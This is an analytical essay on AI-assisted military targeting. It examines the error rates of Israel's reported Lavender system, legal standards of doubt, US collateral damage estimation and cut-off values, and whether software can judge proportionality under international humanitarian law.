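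Errors at the two stages compound. If nine in ten people on a list are fighters, and the tracking system finds the named person nine times in ten, only about 81% of strikes will be aimed at a person who is both a fighter and the one named.

### Signs that stand in for membership

Some features are themselves the facts that make a person a lawful target. Wolf calls these features legally determinative. For example, if the law allows people to be attacked because they are carrying munitions for an armed group, a system that can detect them doing so is using a legally determinative feature. Most of the features available to software are proxies, which only tend to accompany the legally relevant fact.

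Armies used proxies to identify targets long before they had computers. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is only evidence of that. It is very good evidence when armies require uniforms and civilians do not wear them. Members of Hamas's military wing usually cannot be recognised this way, so an attacker must rely on weaker signs. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave examples such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often.

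None of these makes anyone a lawful target, and none is strong evidence on its own. Wolf shows how they might combine. Suppose 90% of people who show all ten of a set of weak features are fighters. For people who show only nine, the figure might be 75% or 80%, depending on which feature is missing. Another feature can greatly lower the probability. If the armed group has no women, a woman who shows the other features might have a 0.1% probability of being a fighter.

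These correlations can break down during war, when the military needs them. War drives civilians from their homes, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians changed phones "all the time" during the fighting. Moving house and switching phones may have helped identify militants before October 2023, but afterwards these features would also have fitted many displaced families. The precaution is to check again, on current data, how well the features identify militants. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that any advertised success rate can mislead because the data keep shifting. She also notes that software can treat remote connections, such as having attended the same school, as links to the enemy.

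The way developers appear to have trained Lavender also makes its mistakes harder to measure. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a tool for finding new suspects, which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which an algorithm looks for people who resemble known suspects among people whose status is unconfirmed. This method does not need a list of confirmed civilians, but without one the developers cannot tell from their data how often the system marks a civilian by mistake. They have to investigate a sample of people to find out.

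### How a small error rate fills a list

"Error rate" can mean two different things. The false positive rate is the share of civilians whom the system wrongly marks as targets. The false discovery rate is the share of the system's proposed targets who are civilians. Wolf defines his "rate of false positives" as the first, but his examples, such as two wrong names among ten proposed, use the second.

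When fighters are a small part of the population, a system that wrongly marks only a small percentage of civilians can still produce a list with a large percentage of wrong names. In a hypothetical territory of 2.3 million people, 30,000 are fighters. If a system finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 1% of the 2.27 million civilians, it will list 27,000 fighters and 22,700 civilians, so about 46% of the names will be wrong.

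| System and review | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Share of the list that is civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of fighters, marks 1% of civilians | 27,000 | 22,700 | 46% |
| Finds 90% of fighters, marks 0.1% of civilians | 27,000 | 2,270 | 8% |
| Lower threshold: finds 95% of fighters, marks 0.2% of civilians | 28,500 | 4,540 | 14% |
| First system, after a reviewer who catches half the errors | 27,000 | 11,350 | 30% |
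| First system, after a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors | 27,000 | 2,270 | 8% |

The share of wrong proposals also depends on where the military uses the system. In a town of 10,000 people with 1,000 fighters, the first system would propose 900 fighters and 90 civilians, so only 9% of its proposals would be wrong. If most of the fighters then left the town, that share would be much higher, even though the software had not changed.

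With a higher threshold score, an attacker mistakes fewer civilians for fighters but misses more fighters. In one of Wolf's examples, people who show every chosen feature are fighters 99% of the time, but only half of all fighters show every feature. An attacker who requires a full match would therefore miss half the fighters. Accepting a 90% match would identify more of them but also misidentify more civilians. Wolf wants commanders to quantify both effects before deciding what is feasible.

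The civilian share of a whole target list can hide the effect of lowering the threshold. In the table, moving from the second system to the third adds 1,500 fighters and 2,270 civilians, which raises the civilian share of the list from 8% to 14%. A commander who looks only at the overall share might tolerate that rise and approve the change without noticing that 60% of the people it adds are civilians.

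### What a reviewer can remove

Wolf calls the share of wrong proposals that a human reviewer catches the detection rate. The last two rows of the table optimistically assume that reviewers never reject a real fighter. Even so, a reviewer who catches half of the first system's errors leaves a list that is 30% civilian. Reviewers would have to catch nine in ten of its errors to match the better system without review.

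Reviewers can catch errors in two ways. They can test a proposal's plausibility by looking at it and some of the data behind it and judging whether it seems right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the whole calculation in the time available, given how many features it may involve. Reviewers can also apply a feature that the software has not used. This can expose errors that are invisible in the original data, but its value depends on how well the new feature separates fighters from civilians.

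According to Abraham's sources, officers reviewing people Lavender had marked as junior militants checked one thing, that the target was male. The Israeli military knew of no women in the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so if the target was a woman, the machine had probably made a mistake. B., one of the sources, said the check took about 20 seconds and that officers could do it by listening to the target's voice.

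If half of the civilians wrongly marked are female, the check can remove half of the errors, as in the fourth row of the table. It will probably remove fewer, because software trained on examples of male militants will tend to mark men. It cannot detect when a marked man is a civilian. The sources said that no other procedure existed to catch those mistakes, and one added that Lavender also marked some minors.

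### Lavender's reported error rate

Abraham's sources said that officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

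Because the sample came from people already marked, the remaining 10% is a false discovery rate. Applied to 37,000 names, that is about 3,700 people wrongly marked, or roughly one in 600 civilians in Gaza. The same 3,700 errors would give a false positive rate of 0.16%, which sounds excellent.

The 10% figure is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13% through chance alone, or some 2,500 to 5,000 people. If analysts drew the sample before the male check, that check would have lowered the number somewhat. But "affiliation with Hamas" is broader than membership of its military wing, so if the analysts counted police officers as correct results, the share of people who were not fighters was above 10%. The figure also excludes strikes that hit the wrong person because a phone had changed hands, which would add to the total, and it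 applies only to the threshold in use when they took the sample.

B. said that on days when the list ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold" because superiors kept demanding more targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine reportedly began to propose police officers and civil defence staff. If this is accurate, the standard of evidence for killing someone depended partly on how many names were left. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that there was no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

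### Israel's reply

The Israeli military rejects this account. In April 2024 it denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", according to Fortune (2024), which said it could not verify the unnamed sources' accounts. The military points to the human approvals its procedure requires, and says that a person's presence in the Lavender database cannot be the sole basis for an attack, however accurate the database is. It adds that the officers who identify targets do not decide whether to strike them.

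The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture by Unit 8200's head of data science. Abraham quotes him as saying "We rank the results and determine the threshold", which describes a system that scores people by their likelihood of being militants. He also stressed in the lecture that humans made the decisions. So there is good evidence, partly from the military itself, that it had a scoring tool. The claim that officers stopped checking the results in late 2023 rests on Abraham's unnamed sources. The IDF's statement describes what its rules require, but doesn't give an error rate or say how often analysts rejected a name.

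Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, have defended the process by arguing that software contributes only at a very preliminary stage. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) summarises their argument that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine each recommendation in a "target room" and sometimes send it back. If so, Lavender's own error rate matters much less than how many errors survive the later checks. The defence therefore depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which nobody has published. That share would have to be high if the software were anything like the first system in the table.

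Elliott thinks both accounts may be true, since the military describes how the process was designed and the sources describe how officers used it under pressure. He points to the pace of the first days, when the air force reported striking 3,600 targets in about 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, which he thinks is too few for diligent review.

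That calculation is weaker than it appears. Ten lawyers could give each of those targets about 17 minutes, and Elliott accepts that some targets had probably been validated before the war. The figures also come from the war's opening days, whereas Abraham's sources say the blanket approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks in. In a comment on the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that lawyers need not review every file and that Elliott trusted anonymous sources too much.

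If the sources are right, did the army do "everything feasible" to verify these targets? B. said that officers at first made further checks and later dropped them, so the checks were evidently possible. Another officer defended the change, saying that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. But most of these men were at home with their families, and the sources say the hurry came from superiors demanding more targets. The army would have to argue that delay across thousands of cases would have left too many fighters free to fight. On Wolf's reading of "feasible", it would need to weigh that against the civilians the checks would have saved.

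### How much doubt is too much?

Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt is enough. During drafting, Australia proposed that the presumption last until the person's status was "otherwise established", while Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that it last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the delegates rejected both amendments.

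Taken literally, the rule would forbid an attack if any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have always attacked some targets despite doubt. The British military manual applies the presumption only in cases of "substantial doubt" and adds that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary seems much stricter. It says that attackers must call for additional information "even if there is only slight doubt" (quoted in Voss (2025), *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*). This can be reconciled with the British manual, because the commentary concerns when an attacker must keep looking and the manual concerns when an attacker must hold fire. An officer with a slight doubt may have to order another look, but may still be allowed to attack if no further information can be obtained in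 time.

The United States has moved towards this position. Since July 2023 the Pentagon's manual, which previously rejected the presumption, has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Commanders may still attack with "some doubt", provided that they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Schmitt welcomed the change in a piece for the Lieber Institute, but acknowledged colleagues' concern that the word "presumption" might make American troops too cautious.

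Scholars have tried to say more about how much certainty is needed. Schmitt and Schauss describe two proposals:

- Geoffrey Corn borrows from the American law on police searches, which demands stronger evidence for greater intrusions. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack conventional military personnel and equipment. Objects that normally serve civilian purposes would require probable cause, and civilians suspected of taking part in the fighting would require evidence that makes this more likely than not. Unconventional targets away from active hostilities would need something close to clear and convincing proof.
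- Adil Haque sets a minimum for every attack on a person. The attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, on evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence to the contrary and is reliable enough to support a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on what would follow from wrongly attacking a civilian or wrongly sparing a fighter. A reasonable belief might be enough for an insurgent leader, while an attack on someone with minor administrative duties might require near-certainty.

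Schmitt rejects any fixed threshold. He thinks an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would harm more civilians. But a suspected commander is valuable only if he really is the commander, so this approach can let the importance of the suspected target make up for weak evidence. Schmitt's answer is to discount the target's value by the chance of misidentification. He has also endorsed something like a minimum: in 2016 he and two co-authors urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status whenever most of the evidence pointed that way, or the officer was not fairly confident of the target.

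On either Haque's or Schmitt's view, an attacker should be more certain about a junior target than a senior one, because killing a low-ranking militant brings a smaller military advantage and so justifies less risk of killing a civilian by mistake. The reported treatment of Lavender's targets was the reverse. One officer told Abraham that verification was worth an analyst's time only when the target was a senior commander.

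### Can a score settle the doubt?

A score is not objectionable merely because it relies on probability. A soldier who fires at someone in an enemy uniform also relies on a correlation, and the law accepts that. If a system's proposals were reliably better than an analyst's judgment, it would be strange to forbid commanders from considering them.

But a score of 90 out of 100 might only mean that the person showed more of the chosen features than most people do, not that there is a 90% chance the person is a fighter. To find out how likely a person with that score is to be a fighter, the military has to investigate people who scored about 90 and count how many were fighters, then do the same for other scores and again whenever conditions change. A single accuracy figure for the whole list, such as the one reported for Lavender, is not enough, because the presumption of civilian status protects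 each person individually, and the person just above the threshold is much more likely to be a civilian than the average person on the list. In the example of the lowered threshold, the added names would fail even a more-likely-than-not test, although 86% of the people on the whole list were fighters.

Even a well-tested score leaves out much of what a commander needs to know. Voss lists questions that decision-makers should ask about any piece of intelligence, including how accurate it is and why, whether there is another explanation, and what other information could disprove it. A score provides part of the answer to the first question. An analyst might discover in an hour that a man exchanged messages with a militant because they are cousins, or that his phone belonged to someone else until last month, but neither fact can be learned from the score.

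The duty to do everything feasible therefore limits what even a high score can justify. If an attacker has time to consult another source that could confirm or refute the proposal, a score of 95 does not excuse failing to do so. If the attacker cannot wait, a properly tested score may be among the best evidence available, and a court would have to decide whether a reasonable commander would have acted on it. No treaty or tribunal has set a minimum score for that decision, so a military that sets one in its software is making its own legal judgment about how much doubt is acceptable.

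## How do militaries estimate civilian harm before a strike, and what can software change?

After verifying a target, an attacker must predict how many civilians the strike will kill or injure, because the choice of weapon and the judgment of proportionality both depend on that prediction. The US military uses a standard procedure called collateral damage estimation, which analysts can carry out with software or by hand using printed tables.

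The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the best public guide to the procedure, because the Pentagon has since replaced it with a classified version. It reduces the method to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still achieve the objective? If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect? Is that number excessive, and does the decision have to go to a higher commander?

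### The no-strike list

Each US regional command keeps a no-strike list of places its forces may not attack. Analysts begin the list by searching an intelligence database for codes that describe each site's use. The more sensitive of its two categories includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. The other includes homes, markets, police stations, food stores, and power and water facilities. Staff must compare the no-strike list with the target list whenever either changes.

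A site such as a school can lose its protection if an enemy stores weapons there. Analysts then add a second record with a hostile code, and the command may choose to strike it. The list is therefore reliable only if its records are correct and current. The databases that American planners used in 1999 did not have the Chinese embassy's correct location, and accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, point to an outdated entry.

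The instruction is stricter about old photographs than about old records. The images used for an estimate should be less than 90 days old, or less than 180 if the commander waives the limit because nothing nearby seems to have changed. A footnote says this limit does not imply any standard for updating the database. An analyst could therefore have a month-old photograph of a building but a ten-year-old description of its use.

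### Five levels of assessment

Analysts draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilians or protected objects inside it. If they find none, the result is "low" and they stop. If they find some, the result is "high" and they move to the next level, where they make a more specific assumption about the weapon and usually draw a smaller area.

| Level | What analysts assume | What a "low" result allows |
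|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Any of those weapons |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular weapon and fuse | That weapon and fuse |
| 4 | Usually a fuse that sets off the bomb underground or inside the target, with the type of building nearby taken into account | That weapon and fuse |
| 5 | The weapon from the earlier levels, plus the number of people at risk | A strike at or below the casualty limit in force |

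The radius of the hazard area depends on how far the weapon's effects reach, how close the weapon lands to its aim point and how accurately the attacker knows the target's position. Weapons specialists combine the aiming and position errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose nine in ten bombs land within 6 metres of the aim point, and the target is within 8 metres of its listed coordinates nine times in ten. The combined error is √(6² + 8²), or 10 metres, which the specialists add to the reach of the blast or fragments.

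People can still be hurt by a strike with a "low" result. At the first three levels, the radius ends where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At the fourth level, the limit is 1% structural damage to neighbouring buildings, and analysts assume that civilians are indoors.

Some targets, such as a telephone exchange that serves both an army and a city, need a casualty estimate however far they are from other buildings. Analysts count everyone inside as a civilian unless they have more specific intelligence. They also count people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into acting as human shields. They do not count voluntary shields, because the United States regards them as taking part in the fighting.

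### A worked estimate

At the fifth level, analysts apply this formula to each affected building:

Expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Analysts estimate the number of people present from a table for the country or region. The table lists types of building, including flats, schools, hospitals and restaurants, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the data. The figures reflect the maximum number of people normally present for each activity, which tends to make the estimate cautious. Analysts may replace these figures with better information about a particular building.

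The casualty factor can only be 1.0 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is 1.0 if any part of their building is within the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches the building.

Suppose an attacker plans to bomb a weapons store at night. The two-storey block of flats next door measures 100 by 60 feet, so it has 12,000 square feet of floor space, half of it inside the hazard area. Part of the block is within the inner half of the radius, so the multiplier is 1.0. If the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 6 × 2 × 1.0, or 12 casualties.

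Commanders have often compared such estimates with a casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. With a cut-off of 15, small changes in the assumptions can alter who decides:

| Change to the example | Expected casualties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Low |
| Twice as many people in the building | 24 | High |
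| Only the outer half of the radius reaches the building | 3 | Low |
| 60% of the building affected instead of 50% | 15 | Low |
| 65% of the building affected | 16 | High |

The last two rows differ by a single step, because analysts round the affected share of a building to the nearest 5% and round the casualty total up. The second row is more worrying. If displaced relatives have moved in and doubled the number of people in the block, the estimate should be 24. The worksheet will still show 12, and the commander will approve the strike without knowing that a higher authority should have decided.

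When the night estimate is above the cut-off but the day estimate is not, analysts restrict the strike to daytime. Under the 2015 rules, if no permitted time brings the estimate down to the cut-off, the defence secretary or the president has to approve the strike, unless they have delegated that power.

### Cut-off values in Iraq and Gaza

The American limits on civilian harm grew out of a missed chance to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. An armed drone found him on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, but a military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel who ran the drone operations cell, told the trade publication Defense Daily that the command responsible held a conference some months later to agree on numerical limits in advance. A commander could then answer the lawyers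 by citing the limit.

The limit on expected civilian deaths was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. The limit also depended on the target. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) puts it at 30 for an expected attack on Osama bin Laden, while Gersten recalled that it was typically zero for a low-level commander.

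Gersten, who later helped run the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15. He said Austin told him to use his own judgment "100 times out of 100". Gersten may have asked only when the case was strong, but if the higher authority always agrees, the limit slows the strike and creates a record without adding much scrutiny.

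The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018, and a spokesman said it had found them neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm, disagreed, telling Defense Daily that there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less harm. David Deptula, a retired air force general, argued that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Woods was describing harm from strikes and Deptula harm from delaying them, and neither cited figures that would show which is greater.

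In Gaza, the reported limits were much higher. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant that Lavender marked, and on several occasions accepted more than 100 deaths to kill a senior commander. The army replied that it assesses each strike individually and does not set such limits by category. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That count is consistent with high limits but doesn't prove them, since it doesn't show how many deaths the officers expected.

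### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge several limits of the method. It excludes people walking or driving past, unless analysts have precise information about them. Analysts assume that the weapon works as designed. They leave out secondary explosions, such as from ammunition stored in the target, because nobody can predict them consistently. The method also doesn't account for flying debris from the blast. Researchers have not measured the effects of this debris, although troops have seen it cause significant harm.

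An American strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 combined two of these problems. An aircraft dropped a 558-pound bomb on a building to kill two snipers on its second floor. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented the Americans from filming the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know so many people were inside, and according to the officer who investigated, he would have refused if he had known. Defense Daily quotes these findings from military documents. A better count of the occupants could have stopped this strike even if nobody had known about the explosives.

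An estimate is also useless if the attacker is wrong about what the building is. The Joint Chiefs note that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. Analysts who estimate casualties have to confirm that someone has identified the target, but they do not normally identify it themselves. If a school is wrongly listed as a barracks, the estimate may leave out its pupils, because the formula for a purely military target counts the people around it but not those inside.

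The method also takes little account of harm that comes later. Analysts model some indirect effects, including floods, radioactive releases and clouds of toxic chemicals, and add the expected casualties to the total. But if civilian power lines are the only concern and the attacker cannot avoid damaging them, the rating is still "low". The formula has no term for hospital patients who die because the power fails, or for families who fall ill after the water pumps stop.

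### Comparing estimates with actual deaths

A military ought to be able to test the method by comparing predicted casualties with actual deaths. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that the US military had not done this in the more than 20 years he had worked on the subject. The Pentagon said it regularly updates the method with data from weapons and strikes, but that measuring how well a particular estimation tool reduces casualties is generally not practical.

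Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, rejected that answer, saying that researchers had observed differences between predicted and actual harm. According to Defense Daily, studies in 2010 and 2018 called for the military to validate the method with real-world data. Correcting it could prevent unexpected civilian deaths if estimates are too low for some kinds of strike, and spare commanders from holding back unnecessarily if they are too high for others.

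The method therefore has no published error rate. Its estimates of weapon effects are based on tests and physics, but its estimate of the number of people present can be little better than a guess. When Garlasco chose targets in Iraq in 2003, his team used old census figures.

The method could be tested by comparing predicted and actual deaths across many strikes, even if individual predictions were inexact. Suppose analysts predicted two deaths in each of 100 strikes, and investigators later counted 500 deaths in total. The estimates would have been too low by a factor of 2.5 on average, even if some were correct. But someone has to keep the predictions and investigate the results, including for strikes that nobody complained about. Otherwise the sample will contain mainly the worst strikes.

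In 2009 the research organisation CNA began analysing military records from Afghanistan, along with information from non-governmental organisations, to find patterns in civilian harm. The international forces changed their tactics in response, and civilian casualties fell by about 20% in the first year, according to Just Security's *Israeli Civilian Harm Mitigation in Gaza*. Other changes in the war may have contributed, and the analysts were not specifically testing casualty estimates.

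More recent official figures do not allow a comparison of expected and actual casualties. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths to American operations in 2025, all from three air strikes in Yemen. Its accounts of those strikes omit the casualties that planners had expected. The units involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the areas were contested. For a strike near Saada, the table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, but the text reverses the figures. The total of 153 deaths matches the table. In Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026), the war correspondent Azmat Khan accuses the Pentagon of lying about civilian deaths.

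The Pentagon may now be less able to improve its records of civilian harm. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that it cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The department's annual report still cites a 2023 instruction that requires commands to collect and archive data on civilian harm. An AI system might well find patterns in such data, but it cannot learn how wrong the estimates were if nobody has recorded the outcomes.

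### Counting people by their phones

Software could most obviously help by replacing the population tables with current information. A 2022 US plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians are, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Garlasco described work with a US university on a tool that would combine data from many phones to show when people were in an area.

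A phone count could reveal that an office block is full at night because families are sheltering there, which a table of typical occupancy would miss. But small children don't carry phones, relatives share them, batteries run out, and a failed network can make a crowded district look deserted. These problems mostly make the count too low, and they are likely to be worst during heavy fighting. A cautious system would treat a sudden loss of phone signals as missing data and fall back on the higher figure.

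Another error arises when software applies a district average to a single house. The Israeli data on how many residents had left covered 620 areas of Gaza, with about 3,700 people per area. One of Abraham's sources said that if half the people in a neighbourhood had left, the program counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. The source said that the army did not watch the house to check, to save time. Another source described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

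In a neighborhood of ten houses with ten residents each, half of the people might leave and the other 50 crowd into two houses, with 25 in each. The program would assign five people to every house, which gives the correct total but the wrong number for each house. If the attacker waits until a suspected militant is at home with his family, the target will be in one of the crowded houses, so the program's estimate will be 20 people too low for the houses the attacker is likely to hit.

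There is some evidence of such crowding in Gaza. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* found that when civilians died alongside relatives in October 2023, an average of at least 15 family members died. Phone data may therefore be best used as a reason to look again at a building, and is weaker grounds for lowering the estimate.

### Faster simulation

The US military already has software that automates much of the estimate. Faster programs could compare many more combinations of weapon, fuse, aim point and time of day. In the worked example, moving the aim point so that only the outer half of the radius reached the flats would reduce the estimate from 12 to 3. Software could find that option in seconds, while staff working by hand might run out of time.

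Simulation can also show the range of possible outcomes, which a single estimate leaves out. Expected occupancy is 12 both for a building known to hold 12 people and for a shelter that has a one-in-ten chance of holding 120 and is otherwise empty. A commander might well approve a strike near the building but want further review before approving one near the shelter.

A faster program that uses the same population table will repeat the table's errors more often. Comparing many versions of a strike also introduces a new error. If software tests 50 versions and selects the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too low by chance. This is most dangerous when staff are looking for any version that falls below a cut-off. As a precaution, someone could recalculate the estimate for the chosen version using independent data on who is in the building.

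The pace of strikes also affects the total harm, because a limit on the expected harm from each strike does not limit the number of strikes. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the United States and Israel struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the war with Iran, or roughly 430 a day. If each strike at that pace had an expected toll of three civilians, the expected daily toll would be about 1,300, even though every strike would be well below a cut-off of 15. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

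### Power, water and hospitals

Software could also trace the indirect effects of an attack on infrastructure. A model might link a substation to the pumps it powers, the pumps to the districts they supply, and those districts to their hospitals. Before approving a strike on the substation, a commander could see that a hospital would lose water within a day. The model might identify a less harmful alternative, such as cutting only the power line that feeds a military base.

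Much of the necessary information is hard to obtain, such as which hospitals have generators, how much fuel they hold, and whether engineers can reach the damage. A model that uses a two-day repair time will badly underestimate the harm if fighting keeps the engineers away for two months. Estimates made separately for each strike would also miss the effect of earlier attacks, since losing one substation may be tolerable if a second still works but disastrous if the second has already been disabled.

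Estimates can also be too high. A long chain of guesses can produce a large, precise-looking death toll with little basis, and commanders may learn to ignore such warnings. A more honest estimate would report the early links, such as the loss of water to a named hospital, separately from the deaths that might follow. The same map of connections could also help an attacker who wanted to make civilians suffer, so a military that builds one has to control who uses it and for what.

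### Below the cut-off but still unlawful

A cut-off value determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. The Joint Chiefs state that nothing in the method adds to or reduces a commander's obligations under the law of war. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014) similarly presents the French forces' method as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

Cut-offs became popular because the legal rule is hard to apply under pressure. According to a commentary in Lawfare, they gave commanders a figure for the civilian harm they could accept in a particular attack or operation. But the law requires commanders to weigh that harm against the military advantage, and a fixed figure doesn't account for how much each target is worth. Twelve expected civilian deaths fall below a cut-off of 15 whatever the target. They might be acceptable in an attack on a headquarters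 directing a major offensive, but they would be plainly excessive in an attack on one guard.

The other duties in Article 57, such as verifying the target and choosing the least harmful weapon, still apply below the limit. The legal comparison also includes damage to homes and other civilian property, although the limit counts only people.

A strike above the cut-off may still be lawful. A government may set the cut-off at zero for political reasons, or because it wants senior officials to review every risk to civilians. According to a comment in War on the Rocks, attackers should restrain themselves more as their doubts increase. A cut-off could help achieve this if staff compared it with the upper end of a range of estimates, or lowered it when the data were old.

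The American instruction makes it easy to confuse whether the harm is excessive with whether a higher commander must decide. The last of its five listed questions covers both, but the explanation of the casualty estimate repeats that question without the part about excessive harm. The legal rule appears later on the same page, but an officer who follows only the shortened question could compare an estimate of 12 deaths with an approval threshold of 15, see that no further approval is needed, and never consider whether the target is worth 12 lives.

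## Can a machine judge proportionality?

Software can help predict that a strike will kill 12 civilians, but it is much less clear that it can decide whether 12 is too many. The proportionality rule requires estimating the expected harm and the anticipated advantage, then judging whether the harm is excessive relative to the advantage.

Expected harm is a forecast that investigators can check afterwards by counting the dead and injured, but lawyers disagree about what else belongs in the count. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, an essay on the legal meanings of proportionality, includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, but leaves out inconvenience and any fear that falls short of terror. Jessica Dorsey, in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), argues for also counting mental harm, displacement and lost livelihoods. A programmer would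 have to choose between these views before the software could calculate expected harm.

Military advantage is also partly a forecast. Analysts can estimate how many missiles a depot holds and how soon the enemy could replace them, but the value of destroying them depends on the commander's plan. In an example from the Lieber Institute essay, an attacker bombs air defences in one area so that the enemy expects an assault there and moves its forces to the wrong place. Software that valued the strikes by the equipment destroyed would miss the advantage gained by misleading the enemy, unless someone had entered the plan.

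Deciding whether harm is "excessive" requires a value judgment rather than a forecast, because lives and military gains have no common unit. In the essay's two clear cases, killing the commander of a major enemy unit could justify significant civilian harm, while killing a few soldiers far from the front might not justify a single civilian death. Comparing body counts does not settle the matter, since an attack that kills six fighters and seven civilians may or may not be lawful. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare defines excessive harm as a "significant imbalance" between harm and advantage, but someone must still decide what is significant. Specialists also disagree about whether some number of civilian deaths is too high whatever the target. The ICRC's commentary suggests that extensive harm is never acceptable, which the essay calls a mistake.

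### One strike, two commanders

Suppose an enemy assembles attack drones on the ground floor of a block of flats. Bombing the workshop would halt production until the enemy could restart it elsewhere, a loss of 60 drones, and would probably kill eight civilians upstairs. Two commanders accept these figures and agree that the 60 drones, if built, would delay next week's advance by about three days. They disagree about whether avoiding that delay justifies eight deaths.

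Their disagreement can be written as a simple formula, under which a commander approves the strike if

H ≤ k × A

Here H is the expected number of civilian deaths, A is the number of drones the enemy would lose, and k is the number of deaths the commander would accept per drone. If the first commander's k is 0.2, the limit is 12 deaths and the strike goes ahead. If the second commander's k is 0.1, the limit is six and the strike does not go ahead.

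Commanders don't think in these terms, and the formula is too crude to use. It ignores injuries and ruined homes, as well as timing, though 60 drones matter more on the eve of an offensive than during a lull. But it separates what software can find out from what it can't. Better intelligence about the workshop can correct H and A, but it can't reveal k, which expresses how much civilian life a military gain is worth.

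A developer could try to derive k from past decisions. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) presents a model that assigns weights to incidental harm and military advantage and compares them. The comparison can therefore be written down, but the weights are hard to justify. Software trained on the strikes a military approved would learn what its commanders were willing to do. If they had routinely accepted 15 deaths for one junior militant, the software would treat that as normal.

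Training a system on examples of lawful and unlawful attacks instead would require many reliable labels, and courts have ruled on very few attacks. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian thinks the shortage may be permanent. Quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020), he asks how a system can learn from precise labels when the legal terms may be deliberately vague, so that people can apply them to new situations and argue about them later.

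Software can sometimes make the disagreement irrelevant. Suppose it finds that most residents leave the block on weekday mornings, when the same bomb would destroy the workshop and kill about three people. Both commanders would approve a strike at that time. Finding this option doesn't require deciding how many lives a drone is worth, because the military advantage is the same at either time.

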